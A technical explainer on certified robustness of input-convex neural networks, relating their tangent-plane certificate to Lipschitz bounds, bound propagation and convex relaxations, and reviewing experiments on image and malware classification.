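An input-convex network can need many more layers than an unrestricted ReLU network. An unrestricted network can find the largest of 1,024 numbers in 10 hidden layers, because each layer compares pairs using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and keeps only the larger number from each pair. An input-convex network can make the first set of comparisons, but in the second it would have to subtract one result from another, which requires a negative weight on a hidden unit. The nested formula from the previous section avoids this subtraction by bringing in one new number per layer, so it takes 1,023 layers.

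Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that an input-convex network needs a depth of at least n − 1 to compute the maximum of n numbers. They also show that for every k, some unrestricted network of depth 2 and size of order k² can't be reproduced by any input-convex network of depth k. If the weights on the input must be nonnegative as well, a ReLU network can't compute or even approximate the maximum at any depth.

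These theorems concern representing functions exactly, but a classifier only needs the right sign at each input. The one-layer construction for cats and dogs gets every sign right on the training set, so depth limits can't explain why training accuracy stops near 75%. They could still put a small convex network at a disadvantage against an unrestricted one of the same size. Max-pooling also avoids the limit on maxima, because it takes a maximum in a single step and preserves convexity.

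Another option is to allow negative weights and check afterwards that the function is convex. Gagneux and colleagues give an exact procedure for checking convexity in small ReLU networks. The certificate would still hold for such a network, except that automatic differentiation may return a wrong slope where two linear pieces of the function meet.

### A class inside a ring

More capacity or better training can't help an input-convex classifier when the other class surrounds the sensitive one, as in the earlier ring example. Suppose the sensitive points all lie within 0.7 of the origin in the plane, and the other class forms a ring at a distance of 1 or more.

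The feature map (x, |x|) solves this with an affine score:

g = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|

The sensitive region is now a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. It contains the inner points and none of the ring. Class 2 is everything outside the diamond. That region isn't convex in the original inputs, but a single flat boundary separates the classes in the four-dimensional feature space. Pfrommer and colleagues trained a classifier on data of this kind and obtained certificates for the inner class.

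The map makes the certified radius smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. At the origin, the score is 1 and its slope with respect to the four features is (0, 0, −1, −1). The l2 norm of the slope is √2 and the map's l2 Lipschitz constant is also √2, so the certified radius is 1/2. The nearest point of the diamond's edge is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71.

The formula loses radius here because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The map stretches distances by √2 only if both copies of the input are counted, and this score ignores the first copy. A tighter bound treats each input separately. Let sᵢ and s′ᵢ be the slopes of the score with respect to the two copies of input i, and let

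tᵢ = |sᵢ| + |s′ᵢ|

Changing input i by dᵢ moves each copy by at most dᵢ, so it lowers the tangent plane by at most tᵢdᵢ. The score divided by the dual norm of t is therefore a valid certified radius. Computing it takes the same forward and backward pass, and it is never smaller than the radius from the original formula.

| Norm | Original formula | Tighter bound | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
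| l1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gain is largest when the score uses only one copy of each input, as it does here. If it uses both copies equally, the two bounds are the same.

The map adds nothing when all the relevant points are on the same side of the mean μ in every coordinate. It folds each input at μ, and the absolute value is affine on either side of the fold, so the score is convex among those points. For example, a classifier that folds at the origin would fail on a ring centred at (3, 3) with radius 1.

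The earlier spam example shows how much the position of the fold matters. One legitimate email contains "prescription" twice, another contains "discount" twice, and the spam message contains each word once. If each word averages 0.5 occurrences per message, the score 2 − |x₁ − 0.5| − |x₂ − 0.5| is 1 for the spam and 0 for both legitimate emails. The filter classifies all three correctly, and the original formula certifies an l1 radius of 0.5 for the spam.

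Most words are much rarer than that. If each averages 0.01 occurrences, the spam's features are at an l1 distance of only 0.02 from the midpoint between those of the legitimate emails. The original formula can then certify at most 0.01, whichever convex function the designer applies to the features. Pixels suit the map better than rare words because their values tend to spread out on both sides of the mean.

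### The map on cats and dogs

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the feature map by training the cats-and-dogs network with and without it, first with cats as the sensitive class and then with dogs. Both versions normalize their inputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding |x − μ|.

Removing the map lowered clean accuracy in both cases and generally increased the certified radii. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the larger radii to the fact that the formula no longer includes the map's Lipschitz constant. The tighter bound above might recover some of the radius lost by using the map, without lowering accuracy.

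Without the feature map, the network's accuracy was about 7 points higher with dogs as the sensitive class, but with the map it was about the same whichever animal was the sensitive class. Pfrommer and colleagues connect the gap to convex separability, which depends on the order of the classes, and suggest that feature maps can reduce the problem.

The training images are convexly separable in both orders, so separability of the training set can't explain the difference between the two orders. Cat images in general may fit inside a convex region better than dog images do, or training may happen to work better in one order.

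The choice of which class to certify also mattered less on other data. Pfrommer and colleagues trained classifiers for all 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits and found that the certified radii were mostly similar when the two digits swapped roles, with exceptions such as 1 and 9. The feature map helped little in telling shirts from T-shirts, so the clearest evidence that it helps comes from one pair of classes.

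### Learned feature maps

A fixed feature map can't adapt to the data. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest more sophisticated maps for future work, and a trained neural network is an obvious candidate. The certificate would then need a proven bound on that network's Lipschitz constant, and the bound would have to be small for the radius to be useful.

The simplest bound on a deep network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. If each of five layers can stretch distances by up to 3, the bound for the whole network is 3⁵ = 243, and a certified radius of 2 in feature space becomes about 0.008 in input space. The true constant may be much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, but a certificate can only use a smaller bound if it has been proven.

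Rescaling the features doesn't change the certified radius. Halving every feature halves the feature map's Lipschitz constant (the most it can stretch any change to the input), but the score then has to be twice as steep to give the same outputs. A good map has to keep the classes far apart relative to its Lipschitz constant.

In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) trained a small classifier to identify the spoken language from the features of a large speech encoder such as Whisper. It reached 97–98% accuracy on five languages. "Convex" in the title refers to the training problem, which they reformulate so that it has no poor local optima. The classifier's scores are not convex functions of the features.

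Feng and colleagues compute a certified radius by dividing the gap between the highest language score and the runner-up by 2B, where B is a bound, computed from the trained weights, on how fast any score can change. The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. No change to the features smaller than this radius can alter the predicted language. A radius for the audio would require also dividing by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, and they warn that global bounds for deep Transformer encoders "can be highly pessimistic". They therefore report stability mainly in feature space and treat any radius for the audio as a conservative diagnostic.

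Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, reaches the same conclusion by a different method. The paper disproves a published certificate based on the curvature of the loss, using a counterexample in which the loss rises by more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows. It then derives a correct bound for changes to the features in a network's last hidden layer. Opazo notes that this bound covers changes to the input only with a separately justified Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network. Even in feature space, the bound loosens quickly in tests on five CIFAR-10 networks. When the features move by 0.001% of their length in the direction of steepest increase, the bound exceeds the actual rise in loss by a median of 4%, but when they move by 1%, it is 38 times too high.

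An attacker can edit the file, image or sound but can't edit the features directly. A small edit may move the features a long way, so a radius in feature space alone doesn't protect against such edits. A convex score on top of a large encoder would have the same problem.

Finding features in which the classes are convex is the easier part. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) includes a short proof that each predicted class forms a convex region in the features entering the last layer, if that layer is linear and followed by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax doesn't change which score is highest, so the network predicts class k wherever the linear score aₖ is higher than every other. Each comparison, aₖ > aⱼ, defines a half-space of the features, and the region for class k is convex because it is the intersection of these half-spaces. This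 holds however the network was trained, but it applies only to the last layer's input features and to predicted labels, which may be wrong.

Hoedt and Klambauer provide some evidence that convex networks also work well on learned features, though they computed no robustness certificates. They predicted twelve kinds of toxicity from 512 numbers per molecule, which a separately trained network had computed from the chemical structure. Each prediction is a single convex score, as in a one-sided classifier. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic molecule scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The average for convex networks over the twelve tasks was 80.6% with their initialization and 78.3% with standard starting weights. They describe the results as close to those of an ordinary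 network, but the difference varied by task. With their initialization, the convex network scored 81.8% on one task, against 79.2% for the ordinary network, and 81.4% on another, against 86.2%.

For malware detection, the softmax result means that an ordinary network already contains a feature-convex classifier. If its last layer has one linear score for clean software and one for each malware family, the highest malware score minus the clean score is convex in the features, as in the earlier design with several sensitive classes. The size of the certified radius then depends largely on how small a Lipschitz constant the designer can prove for the earlier layers.

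## How does the convex certificate relate to Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation?

Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation also work on input-convex networks. Like the convex certificate, they give a lower bound on the score near an input, so we can compare the certified radii from all three methods on the same network.

### Lipschitz bounds

Without a feature map, the convex radius is g(x)/‖s‖∗, where s is the slope at the input. The Lipschitz radius is g(x)/Lip(g), which uses the steepest slope anywhere. The convex radius is therefore never smaller:

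g(x)/‖s‖∗ ≥ g(x)/Lip(g)

This holds for any subgradient s, including those at creases. A step of length one in the direction where the tangent plane rises fastest raises the plane by ‖s‖∗. The score lies on or above the plane, so it rises by at least as much. It can't rise by more than Lip(g), so ‖s‖∗ ≤ Lip(g).

The two-unit network from earlier has four possible slopes: (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The largest dual norm among them is 2 in all three norms. At (0.5, 2) the score is 1.5 and the slope is (1, 1), which gives these radii:

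| Norm | Convex radius | Lipschitz radius |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| l2 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| l-infinity | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Lipschitz column uses the true constant. For a large network, people usually compute an upper bound instead, such as the product of the layers' constants. In l-infinity, each layer of the small network can double the size of a change, so the product is 4 and the radius drops to 0.375.

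Using only the slopes near the input can improve the Lipschitz radius, but for a general network the bound must use the steepest slope in the whole ball. At (1.9, 2) the score is 2.9 and the slope is (1, 1), but the slope is (2, 0) just across the nearby crease. A local Lipschitz bound has to use the steeper slope and gives an l2 radius of 1.45. The convex certificate gives a radius of 2.05, which is exact. It needs only the slope at the input, because a convex score never falls below its tangent plane, even where nearby slopes are steeper.

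The advantage disappears at inputs where the slope is steepest. At (3, 2), for example, both methods give 2.5 in every norm. There is no advantage at any class 1 input if the slope has the same dual norm throughout class 1, as it does when the score is the l2 distance to class 2. Designers of Lipschitz networks also try to keep the slope close to its limit in many places. Trockman and Kolter use orthogonal layers, which help because they preserve l2 lengths.

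The inequality compares two certificates for one convex network. It doesn't imply that a trained convex network will have larger radii than a separately trained Lipschitz network, which can have a nonconvex class 2 region and certify both classes. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) also stress that Lipschitz certificates add no computation at prediction time, since the constant is known in advance and no backward pass is needed. For a classifier with several scores, their l2 radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 times the constant. The √2 is needed because one score can fall while the other rises, so a classifier with a single score avoids it.

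With a feature map, the Lipschitz radius can be larger than the convex one. The earlier classifier with score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| has a convex l2 radius of 0.5 at the origin. As a function of the original input, its score has an l2 Lipschitz constant of √2, so the Lipschitz radius is 0.71. The convex radius is smaller because, as before, its formula combines two worst cases that can't occur together. If the Lipschitz method multiplies separate constants for the map and the convex network, it has the same problem, and its radius is again no larger than the convex one.

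### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the simplest form of bound propagation. It replaces every number in the network with a range and works forward from the input. For the two-unit network at (3, 2), an l-infinity radius of 1.5 gives:

1. The inputs are in the ranges x₁ ∈ [1.5, 4.5] and x₂ ∈ [0.5, 3.5].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is in [2, 8], and the difference x₁ − x₂ is in [−2, 4].
3. After ReLU, the ranges are [2, 8] and [0, 4].
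4. The score adds the two units and subtracts 1, so it is in [1, 11].

The lower limit is positive, which certifies the radius. For any radius r between 0.5 and 2.5, the same steps give a lower limit of 4 − 2r, so the method certifies every radius below 2. The tangent plane certifies a radius of 2.5, which is exact.

The intervals lose 0.5 because they treat the hidden units as independent. The first unit is smallest when x₂ is low, and the second when x₂ is high. At r = 2 the intervals combine both minima and give a lower bound of 0, but the true minimum score is 1.

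Interval bounds can also certify a larger radius than the tangent plane. For a one-input network with score ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) − 1, the score at x = 3 is 3 and the slope is 2, so the convex radius is 1.5. Both hidden units are smallest at the lower end of the input range, so the interval lower bound is exact and certifies the true radius of 2.

Interval bounds also depend on how the network computes its function. For example, if a network computes |x| on [−1, 1] as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum. If it uses −x + 2ReLU(x) instead, the lower bound drops to −1. The tangent plane is the same for both versions wherever the function is differentiable.

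### Linear bounds

A more accurate approach is to bound each unit by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), does this for balls in any lp norm. For a ReLU network, it finds a lower bound on the score in four steps:

1. Find a range [l, u] for the argument v of each ReLU over the ball.
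2. If the range doesn't cross zero, ReLU(v) is exactly v or exactly 0. If it does, enclose ReLU(v) between a lower line λv, with λ between 0 and 1, and the upper line u(v − l)/(u − l).
3. Working backwards from the score, replace each ReLU with one of its lines. Use the lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
4. At the input, this leaves a linear function a · x + c that is never above the score inside the ball. Its minimum over the ball is its value at the centre minus r‖a‖∗.

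Many later methods, including *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), use the sign rule from step 3. Step 2 has no single best lower line. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that every slope from 0 to 1 gives a line that no other valid line improves on across the whole range.

In an input-convex network, the score's weights on the last hidden layer are nonnegative, so step 3 uses only lower lines there. Multiplying these weights by the slopes λ ≥ 0 and by the preceding layer's nonnegative weights gives nonnegative coefficients again, so step 3 never uses the upper lines at any depth.

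We can set each λ to the slope of its ReLU at the input being certified, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Each lower line then equals its ReLU at that input, so the final linear function equals the score there. Its coefficients come from the same multiplications as the gradient in a backward pass, so it is the score's tangent plane at that input. Step 4 then gives the convex certificate.

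For a network with one hidden layer, ordinary CROWN already sets λ this way. A common rule sets λ = 1 if a unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and λ = 0 otherwise. In the first layer, the range is centred on the unit's value at the input, so the rule gives λ = 1 exactly when the unit is on. In deeper layers, the range may not be centred on that value, so the rule may give a different slope.

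The convex certificate is therefore a special case of linear bound propagation, but it takes much less computation. Since λv is never above ReLU(v), the lower lines hold everywhere and step 1 is unnecessary. The same plane works for every radius, so one division gives the largest radius it can certify. For a general network, the upper lines depend on the ranges, which depend on the radius, so each radius needs its own run.

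### Better slopes

The slope at the input is not always the best choice of λ. At (3, 2) in the two-unit network, keep λ = 1 for the first unit and vary it for the second. The lower bound is

(1 + λ)x₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ − 1

which equals 4 + λ at (3, 2). Dividing by the dual norm of its slope gives these radii:

| λ for the second unit | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tangent plane) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
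| 0.25 | 3.4 | 2.92 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Exact radius | 4 | 2.92 | 2.5 |

Each exact radius appears in one of the first three rows. The best λ depends on the norm, but some choice is always exact for an input-convex ReLU network with no feature map. The planes that different choices of λ produce form a convex family, because a weighted average of any two is also in the family. The network's score at each point is the height of the highest plane there. By a standard minimax theorem, some plane in the family has the same minimum over the ball as the score, so the λ that produces it is exact.

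The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to these adjustable slopes, which the program improves by gradient steps. On a general network, even the best slopes can leave a gap, which the program closes by splitting the problem into cases. For class 1 inputs of an input-convex network, splitting is unnecessary in principle. A user could start from the tangent plane and adjust the slopes for a few steps, getting a valid radius after each one.

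Closing the gap between the closed formula's bound and the exact l2 radius at (3, 2) takes extra computation, so some trade-off between efficiency and tightness remains, although Pfrommer and colleagues write that their formula avoids such trade-offs altogether. The trade-off is milder than for general networks because the starting bound takes little computation and finding the exact radius doesn't require an exponential search.

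### The linear-programming relaxation

Another way to bound the score is to keep all the lines for each ReLU and let a linear program find the lowest score consistent with them. If z is the output of a ReLU whose argument v ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the constraints are:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

These three constraints form a triangle, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that it is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU as a function of v. Methods that enclose each unit separately therefore cannot be tighter, which is the "barrier" in the title. For many general networks, even this relaxation leaves a large gap between the robustness it can prove and the robustness observed under attack.

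For class 1 inputs of an input-convex network, the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum score over the ball. The earlier linear program for the exact radius used only the first two constraints. Adding the third can't lower the minimum, since it only removes feasible points, and can't raise the minimum above its true value, because the network's real values satisfy all three constraints.

Liu and colleagues prove a closely related result for optimization problems that contain an input-convex network. The exact formulation uses integer variables to record which units are on. They relax these variables to allow fractional values and show that, for every fixed input, the relaxed program's lowest output equals the network's output, so minimizing over the input as well gives the true minimum.

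### An impossibility result for convex functions

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that seems to contradict this. They asked whether certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones because of a basic limit of the relaxations. They report in their abstract that, even with the most precise single-neuron relaxations, it is impossible to build precisely analysable ReLU networks for functions of several inputs that are convex, monotone and piecewise linear. One such function is max(x, y), which an input-convex network computes as y + ReLU(x − y).

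The two results are compatible because Baader and colleagues call a relaxation "precise" only if it gives the exact minimum and maximum output for every box of inputs, while a one-sided certificate needs only the minimum.

In their proof, the relaxation fails to give the exact maximum. The example is max(x, y), written as y + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between 0 and 1. Since x − y is between −1 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although max(x, y) is never more than 1. The lower constraints give max(x, y) itself, so the minimum is exact.

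Every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has this problem. For any such network, Baader and colleagues find a small region around a point with x = y where each ReLU either switches between active and inactive along the line x = y or doesn't switch at all. In this region, they can replace the whole network with y + ReLU(x − y) without loosening the relaxation. The replacement's upper bound is loose, so the original network's must be too.

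The impossibility therefore comes from requiring an exact upper bound. If the definition required only exact lower bounds, the theorem would be false for convex functions. An input-convex network can compute any convex function with finitely many linear pieces, and the triangle relaxation of that network gives its exact minimum on every box.

With only one input, the upper bound can also be exact, because a convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint and the upper line for a ReLU is exact at both ends of its range. In the two-input example, the upper line for ReLU(x − y) is exact at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 too high at (1, 1), where the bound on the score is largest.

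The upper bound matters only for certifying class 2, the side where exact certification is NP-hard in l-infinity.

### Several neurons at once

A relaxation can get past the single-neuron barrier by describing a ReLU in terms of all the inputs to its pre-activation instead of the pre-activation alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) derives the tightest convex relaxation of this kind when the inputs lie in a box. It may need exponentially many inequalities, but a solver can add them as needed because finding one that a proposed solution violates takes only linear time.

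For max(x, y) on the unit square, this approach adds the constraints z ≤ x and z ≤ 1 − y, where z is the output of the ReLU. The second gives y + z ≤ 1, so the upper bound is exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends the argument to any number of inputs by nesting maxima, using joint constraints for only one unit per layer.

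They also prove that a stronger relaxation, which treats all the units of a layer jointly and as tightly as possible, can still give arbitrarily loose bounds on some networks. A relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers at once also fails on some networks, unless that fraction is all of them. However, they show that for any continuous piecewise linear function on a given polytope, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact bounds under the layer-by-layer relaxation. Their general construction isn't a practical algorithm, because it adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, which must already be known.

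Their introductory example of a failed lower bound depends on weights that an input-convex network can't have. The first layer outputs two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Over the input box, the first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). A convex relaxation must include the midpoint, where the score is 0, so its lower bound is at most 0 although the true minimum is 1. Computing |u₁ − 1| requires the unit ReLU(1 − u₁), which puts a weight of −1 on the hidden unit u₁. Nonnegative hidden weights rule out this kind of failure, as they do in the linear program for the exact radius.

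Multi-neuron relaxations therefore can't improve the best lower bound for an input-convex network, because the triangle relaxation already makes it exact. They can tighten the upper bound. If the network has no passthrough weights, its score is a convex function of the values at any hidden layer. The maximum of a convex function stays the same when weighted averages of the reachable values are included. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation would thus also give an exact upper bound for such a network, and with it exact certificates for class 2. However, because of the NP-hardness result, no known method can compute this relaxation efficiently in every case.

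### How the radius scales with dimension

For a given score and slope, the l1 radius is at least as large as the l2 radius, which is at least as large as the l-infinity radius. The gaps depend on how the slope is spread over the inputs. If only one input matters, all three radii are equal. If d inputs matter equally, the l1 radius is √d times the l2 radius and d times the l-infinity radius.

To see the effect of dimension alone, enlarge a 28 × 28 image to 280 × 280 by replacing each pixel with 100 copies, and let the classifier average the copies before doing anything else. The score is the same as before, but each copy has only one hundredth of the original pixel's slope:

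| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the slope | Convex radius |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 100 times smaller | 100 times longer |
| l2 | 10 times smaller | 10 times longer |
| l-infinity | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The enlarged image has longer radii but is no harder to attack in practice, since brightening every pixel by 0.1 also has an l1 size 100 times larger there. The exact radii grow by the same factors as the certified ones, so the useful comparison is with other certificates on the same images.

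When the image is enlarged, a method that certifies in l2 gains less in l1 than the convex certificate does. Its l2 radius is also a valid l1 radius, because a perturbation's l2 norm never exceeds its l1 norm, but that radius grows by a factor of 10, while the convex l1 radius grows by a factor of 100. Randomized smoothing probably has a similar disadvantage. For a given majority, its radius is proportional to the noise level, and averaging 100 independently noisy copies lets the classifier tolerate about 10 times as much noise per pixel. In this idealized case, the convex radius grows 10 times as much as the smoothing radius in l1 and by the same factor in l2.

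In l-infinity, the convex radius doesn't grow, and the competing methods include some built for that norm, such as the distance-based networks of Zhang and colleagues. The l2 gradient penalty used to train the convex networks also constrains them only weakly in this norm. The formula should therefore compare best in l1 and worst in l-infinity.

Pfrommer and colleagues, whose results were strongest in l1, gave a similar explanation earlier, but they expect the l1 norm of the gradient to grow in proportion to the input size. That happens only if the individual slopes stay the same size. In the averaging example, the slopes shrink just enough to keep the norm constant. Real inputs can fall anywhere between these cases, since a longer file may contain new information instead of repeating the old.

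Linear bound propagation also divides by a dual norm, so it benefits from high dimension in the same way. This fits Pfrommer and colleagues' report that α,β-CROWN was the only method to rival their l1 certificates.

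## How large are the certified radii in experiments?

In experiments, convex networks compare best with other methods in the l1 norm and worst in l-infinity, as expected from the dual norms. The main measurements come from Pfrommer and colleagues, who in 2023 tested their classifiers against seven others on four binary classification tasks.

### The tasks

Three of the tasks use pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, taken from standard collections of small images: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST (handwritten digits), shirts and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing), and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Easier pairs would have made every method look better than it is. For example, a network can often recognize a ship from the blue water around it.

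The fourth task uses Malimg, a collection of malware files converted to 512 × 512 grayscale images. Each pixel is one byte of the file.

An l1 radius of 10 covers any perturbation whose absolute pixel changes add up to less than 10. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this includes turning nine black pixels white.

Pfrommer and colleagues evaluated each method on the first 1,000 test items, at the threshold where its accuracy is the same on both classes. A curve of certified accuracy against radius therefore starts at the method's clean accuracy. If about half of the items belong to the sensitive class, a certified accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small gap between two curves may be due to chance.

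The convex networks are the small ones described earlier. The competing classifiers differ from them in size as well as in method:

| Method | Norm it certifies directly | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | l2 | ResNet-18; a 40-layer Wide ResNet for cats and dogs |
| Laplacian and uniform smoothing | l1 | Same as above |
| Splitting noise | l1 | Same as above |
| Cayley layers | l2 | 200 and 50 hidden units for digits; ResNet-9 for clothing, cats and dogs |
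| l-infinity-distance network | l-infinity | 5 or 6 layers, with 5,120 neurons per hidden layer |
| α,β-CROWN | Any | One hidden layer of 200 units |

Splitting noise, a method by Levine and Feizi, is related to randomized smoothing. It goes through a finite list of noise patterns instead of sampling them, so its certificates hold with certainty. They cover only quantized changes, which move in fixed steps. This limit matters little for image files and malware, whose bytes take only 256 values, though Pfrommer and colleagues count it as a drawback.

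### Results in l1

In the l1 norm, the convex networks' certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks, and only α,β-CROWN rivalled them. The plotted radii extend to about 15 for digits, about 30 for clothing and for cats versus dogs, and about 10,000 for malware.

The clean accuracies show what each method gave up to reach its radii:

| Method | Digits | Malware | Clothing | Cats and dogs |
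|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Laplacian smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Uniform smoothing | 99.6% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 67.2% |
| Splitting noise | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% |
| Cayley layers | 100% | – | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| l-infinity-distance network | 100% | – | 79.4% | – |

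Methods that are each balanced to be equally accurate on both classes can still differ from one another in accuracy. On cats and dogs, the Cayley network is 8 points more accurate than the convex one at radius zero, so it must also have higher certified accuracy at very small radii. The convex network overtakes it at larger radii. On this task, the Cayley network is therefore the better choice for tiny perturbations, and the convex network is better for large l1 perturbations.

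None of these classifiers is good at telling cats from dogs. The convex network misclassifies almost a third of unaltered images, while random guessing would misclassify half.

Part of the convex networks' lead over Gaussian smoothing arises because sampling limits the radius that smoothing can certify. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* gives the radius in a two-class problem as σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a proven lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A finite sample cannot prove that p equals 1, so the radius is limited for a given σ. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, and the certificate may fail with probability 0.001, then p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ.

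No Gaussian certificate in these experiments can be larger than that:

| Task | Noise σ | Largest possible radius, l1 or l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Malware | 14 | 53 |

The limit on Gaussian smoothing's certified radius is the same in l1 and l2 because the l2 radius is reused for l1. On digits, its certified accuracy therefore falls to zero by an l1 radius of 2.9, however robust the smoothed classifier is. More noise would raise the limit but lower the accuracy.

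### Results in l2 and l-infinity

In l2, the convex radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing.

The distance-based networks of Zhang and colleagues had much better certified robustness in the l-infinity norm on digits and clothing, although their clean accuracy on clothing was about 4 points lower than the convex network's. On cats versus dogs, their accuracy stayed near 50% throughout training. They did learn to distinguish planes from cars, so they seem to fail when classes differ only in fine detail.

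Pfrommer and colleagues describe their l-infinity radii as comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN. Matching smoothing is easy in this norm, because a Gaussian certificate must be divided by the square root of the number of inputs to hold in l-infinity, which caps it at about 0.10 on digits and on cats and dogs. Splitting noise does worse, because an l1 radius must be divided by the number of inputs. The specialized network is the more informative comparison, and it clearly outperforms the feature-convex network on the two tasks where it works.

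### Malware against malware

The malware experiment included no clean software because licensing generally prevents researchers from distributing it. Pfrommer and colleagues instead separated one malware family from others. Class 2, which stands in for clean software, is Allaple.A, the largest family in the collection, with 2,949 files. Class 1, the sensitive class, is a random sample of the same size from the other 24 families. The certificates therefore prove that small changes to a file from those families can't make the classifier label it Allaple.A.

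This setup probably makes the task easier than real malware detection. Members of a single family presumably resemble one another, while clean software varies far more, so it is harder to enclose in a convex region without including malware.

The 97.9% clean accuracy may also overstate how well the network handles new files. The test set is a random 20% of the collection, so the training set is likely to contain files closely related to a test file. At least one family, Yuner.A, contains duplicated images.

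The convex network's l1 radii on this task were about two orders of magnitude larger than those from smoothing. In a second experiment with the same architecture, Pfrommer and colleagues plotted the radii for four common malware families. These ranged from about 5,000 to 12,000 in l1, from 50 to 90 in l2 and from 0.14 to 0.24 in l-infinity. An l1 radius of 10,000 covers arbitrary changes to nearly 10,000 bytes, or 4% of the image, though this alone does not show how well the certificate protects against a malware author.

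With no feature map, the ratio of the l2 radius to the l-infinity radius gives a lower bound on how many bytes of a file affect the score locally. This ratio equals the l1 norm of the slope divided by its l2 norm, so it can't exceed √k if only k bytes affect the score. The plotted radii give a ratio of about 360, so at least about 130,000 of the 262,144 bytes, or roughly half the file, must affect it. Spreading the score over this many bytes favours l1 certificates.

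Gaussian smoothing could not have matched these l1 radii at any noise level. Two images of this size are at most √262,144 = 512 apart in l2, so an l2 radius can't exceed 512 unless the classifier puts every image in the same class. The convex l1 radii are at least ten times larger than that limit.

The comparison with the other kinds of noise is less conclusive. Laplacian and uniform noise certify l1 directly, so the limit of 512 doesn't apply to them. Pfrommer and colleagues ran both at σ = 14, the highest level in their search. Clean accuracy was still at least 98%, so more noise would probably have given larger radii. For splitting noise they stopped at σ = 100, where accuracy was still 98.6%, because each file already took several minutes. The factor of 100 therefore depends partly on where the search stopped.

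In l2, Gaussian smoothing with more noise might certify larger radii than the convex networks. At σ = 14, the largest radius it can certify is 53, close to the bottom of the convex networks' range of 50 to 90, and doubling the noise would double that limit.

The Cayley and l-infinity-distance networks are missing from this task because they took too long to run. This is the only task without either network, and it is also where the convex method has its largest advantage.

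The second experiment used the two-stage classifier mentioned earlier, with a ResNet-18 as its second stage. The clean files were again stand-ins. The overall accuracy of 96.5% covers both stages, so mistaking one malware family for another lowers it but doesn't affect the certificate. Radii differed between families, and a family with large radii in one norm tended to have large radii in the others. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the families with larger radii lie further from the clean files.

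### How training and the choice of classes affect the radii

Pfrommer and colleagues measured how much accuracy the gradient penalty costs by training the cats-and-dogs network with five values of the multiplier λ:

| λ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% |
| 0.0025 | 70.6% |
| 0.005 | 68.2% |
| 0.0075 (used in the main comparison) | 68.0% |
| 0.01 | 65.8% |

At the chosen setting, the loss of accuracy is 4.6 points, about a fifth of the network's margin over guessing. The paper calls this loss minimal. Without the penalty, the convex network is nearly as accurate as splitting noise but has smaller radii. The feature map matters more for accuracy. In a separate comparison with cats as the sensitive class, removing it lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 60.2%.

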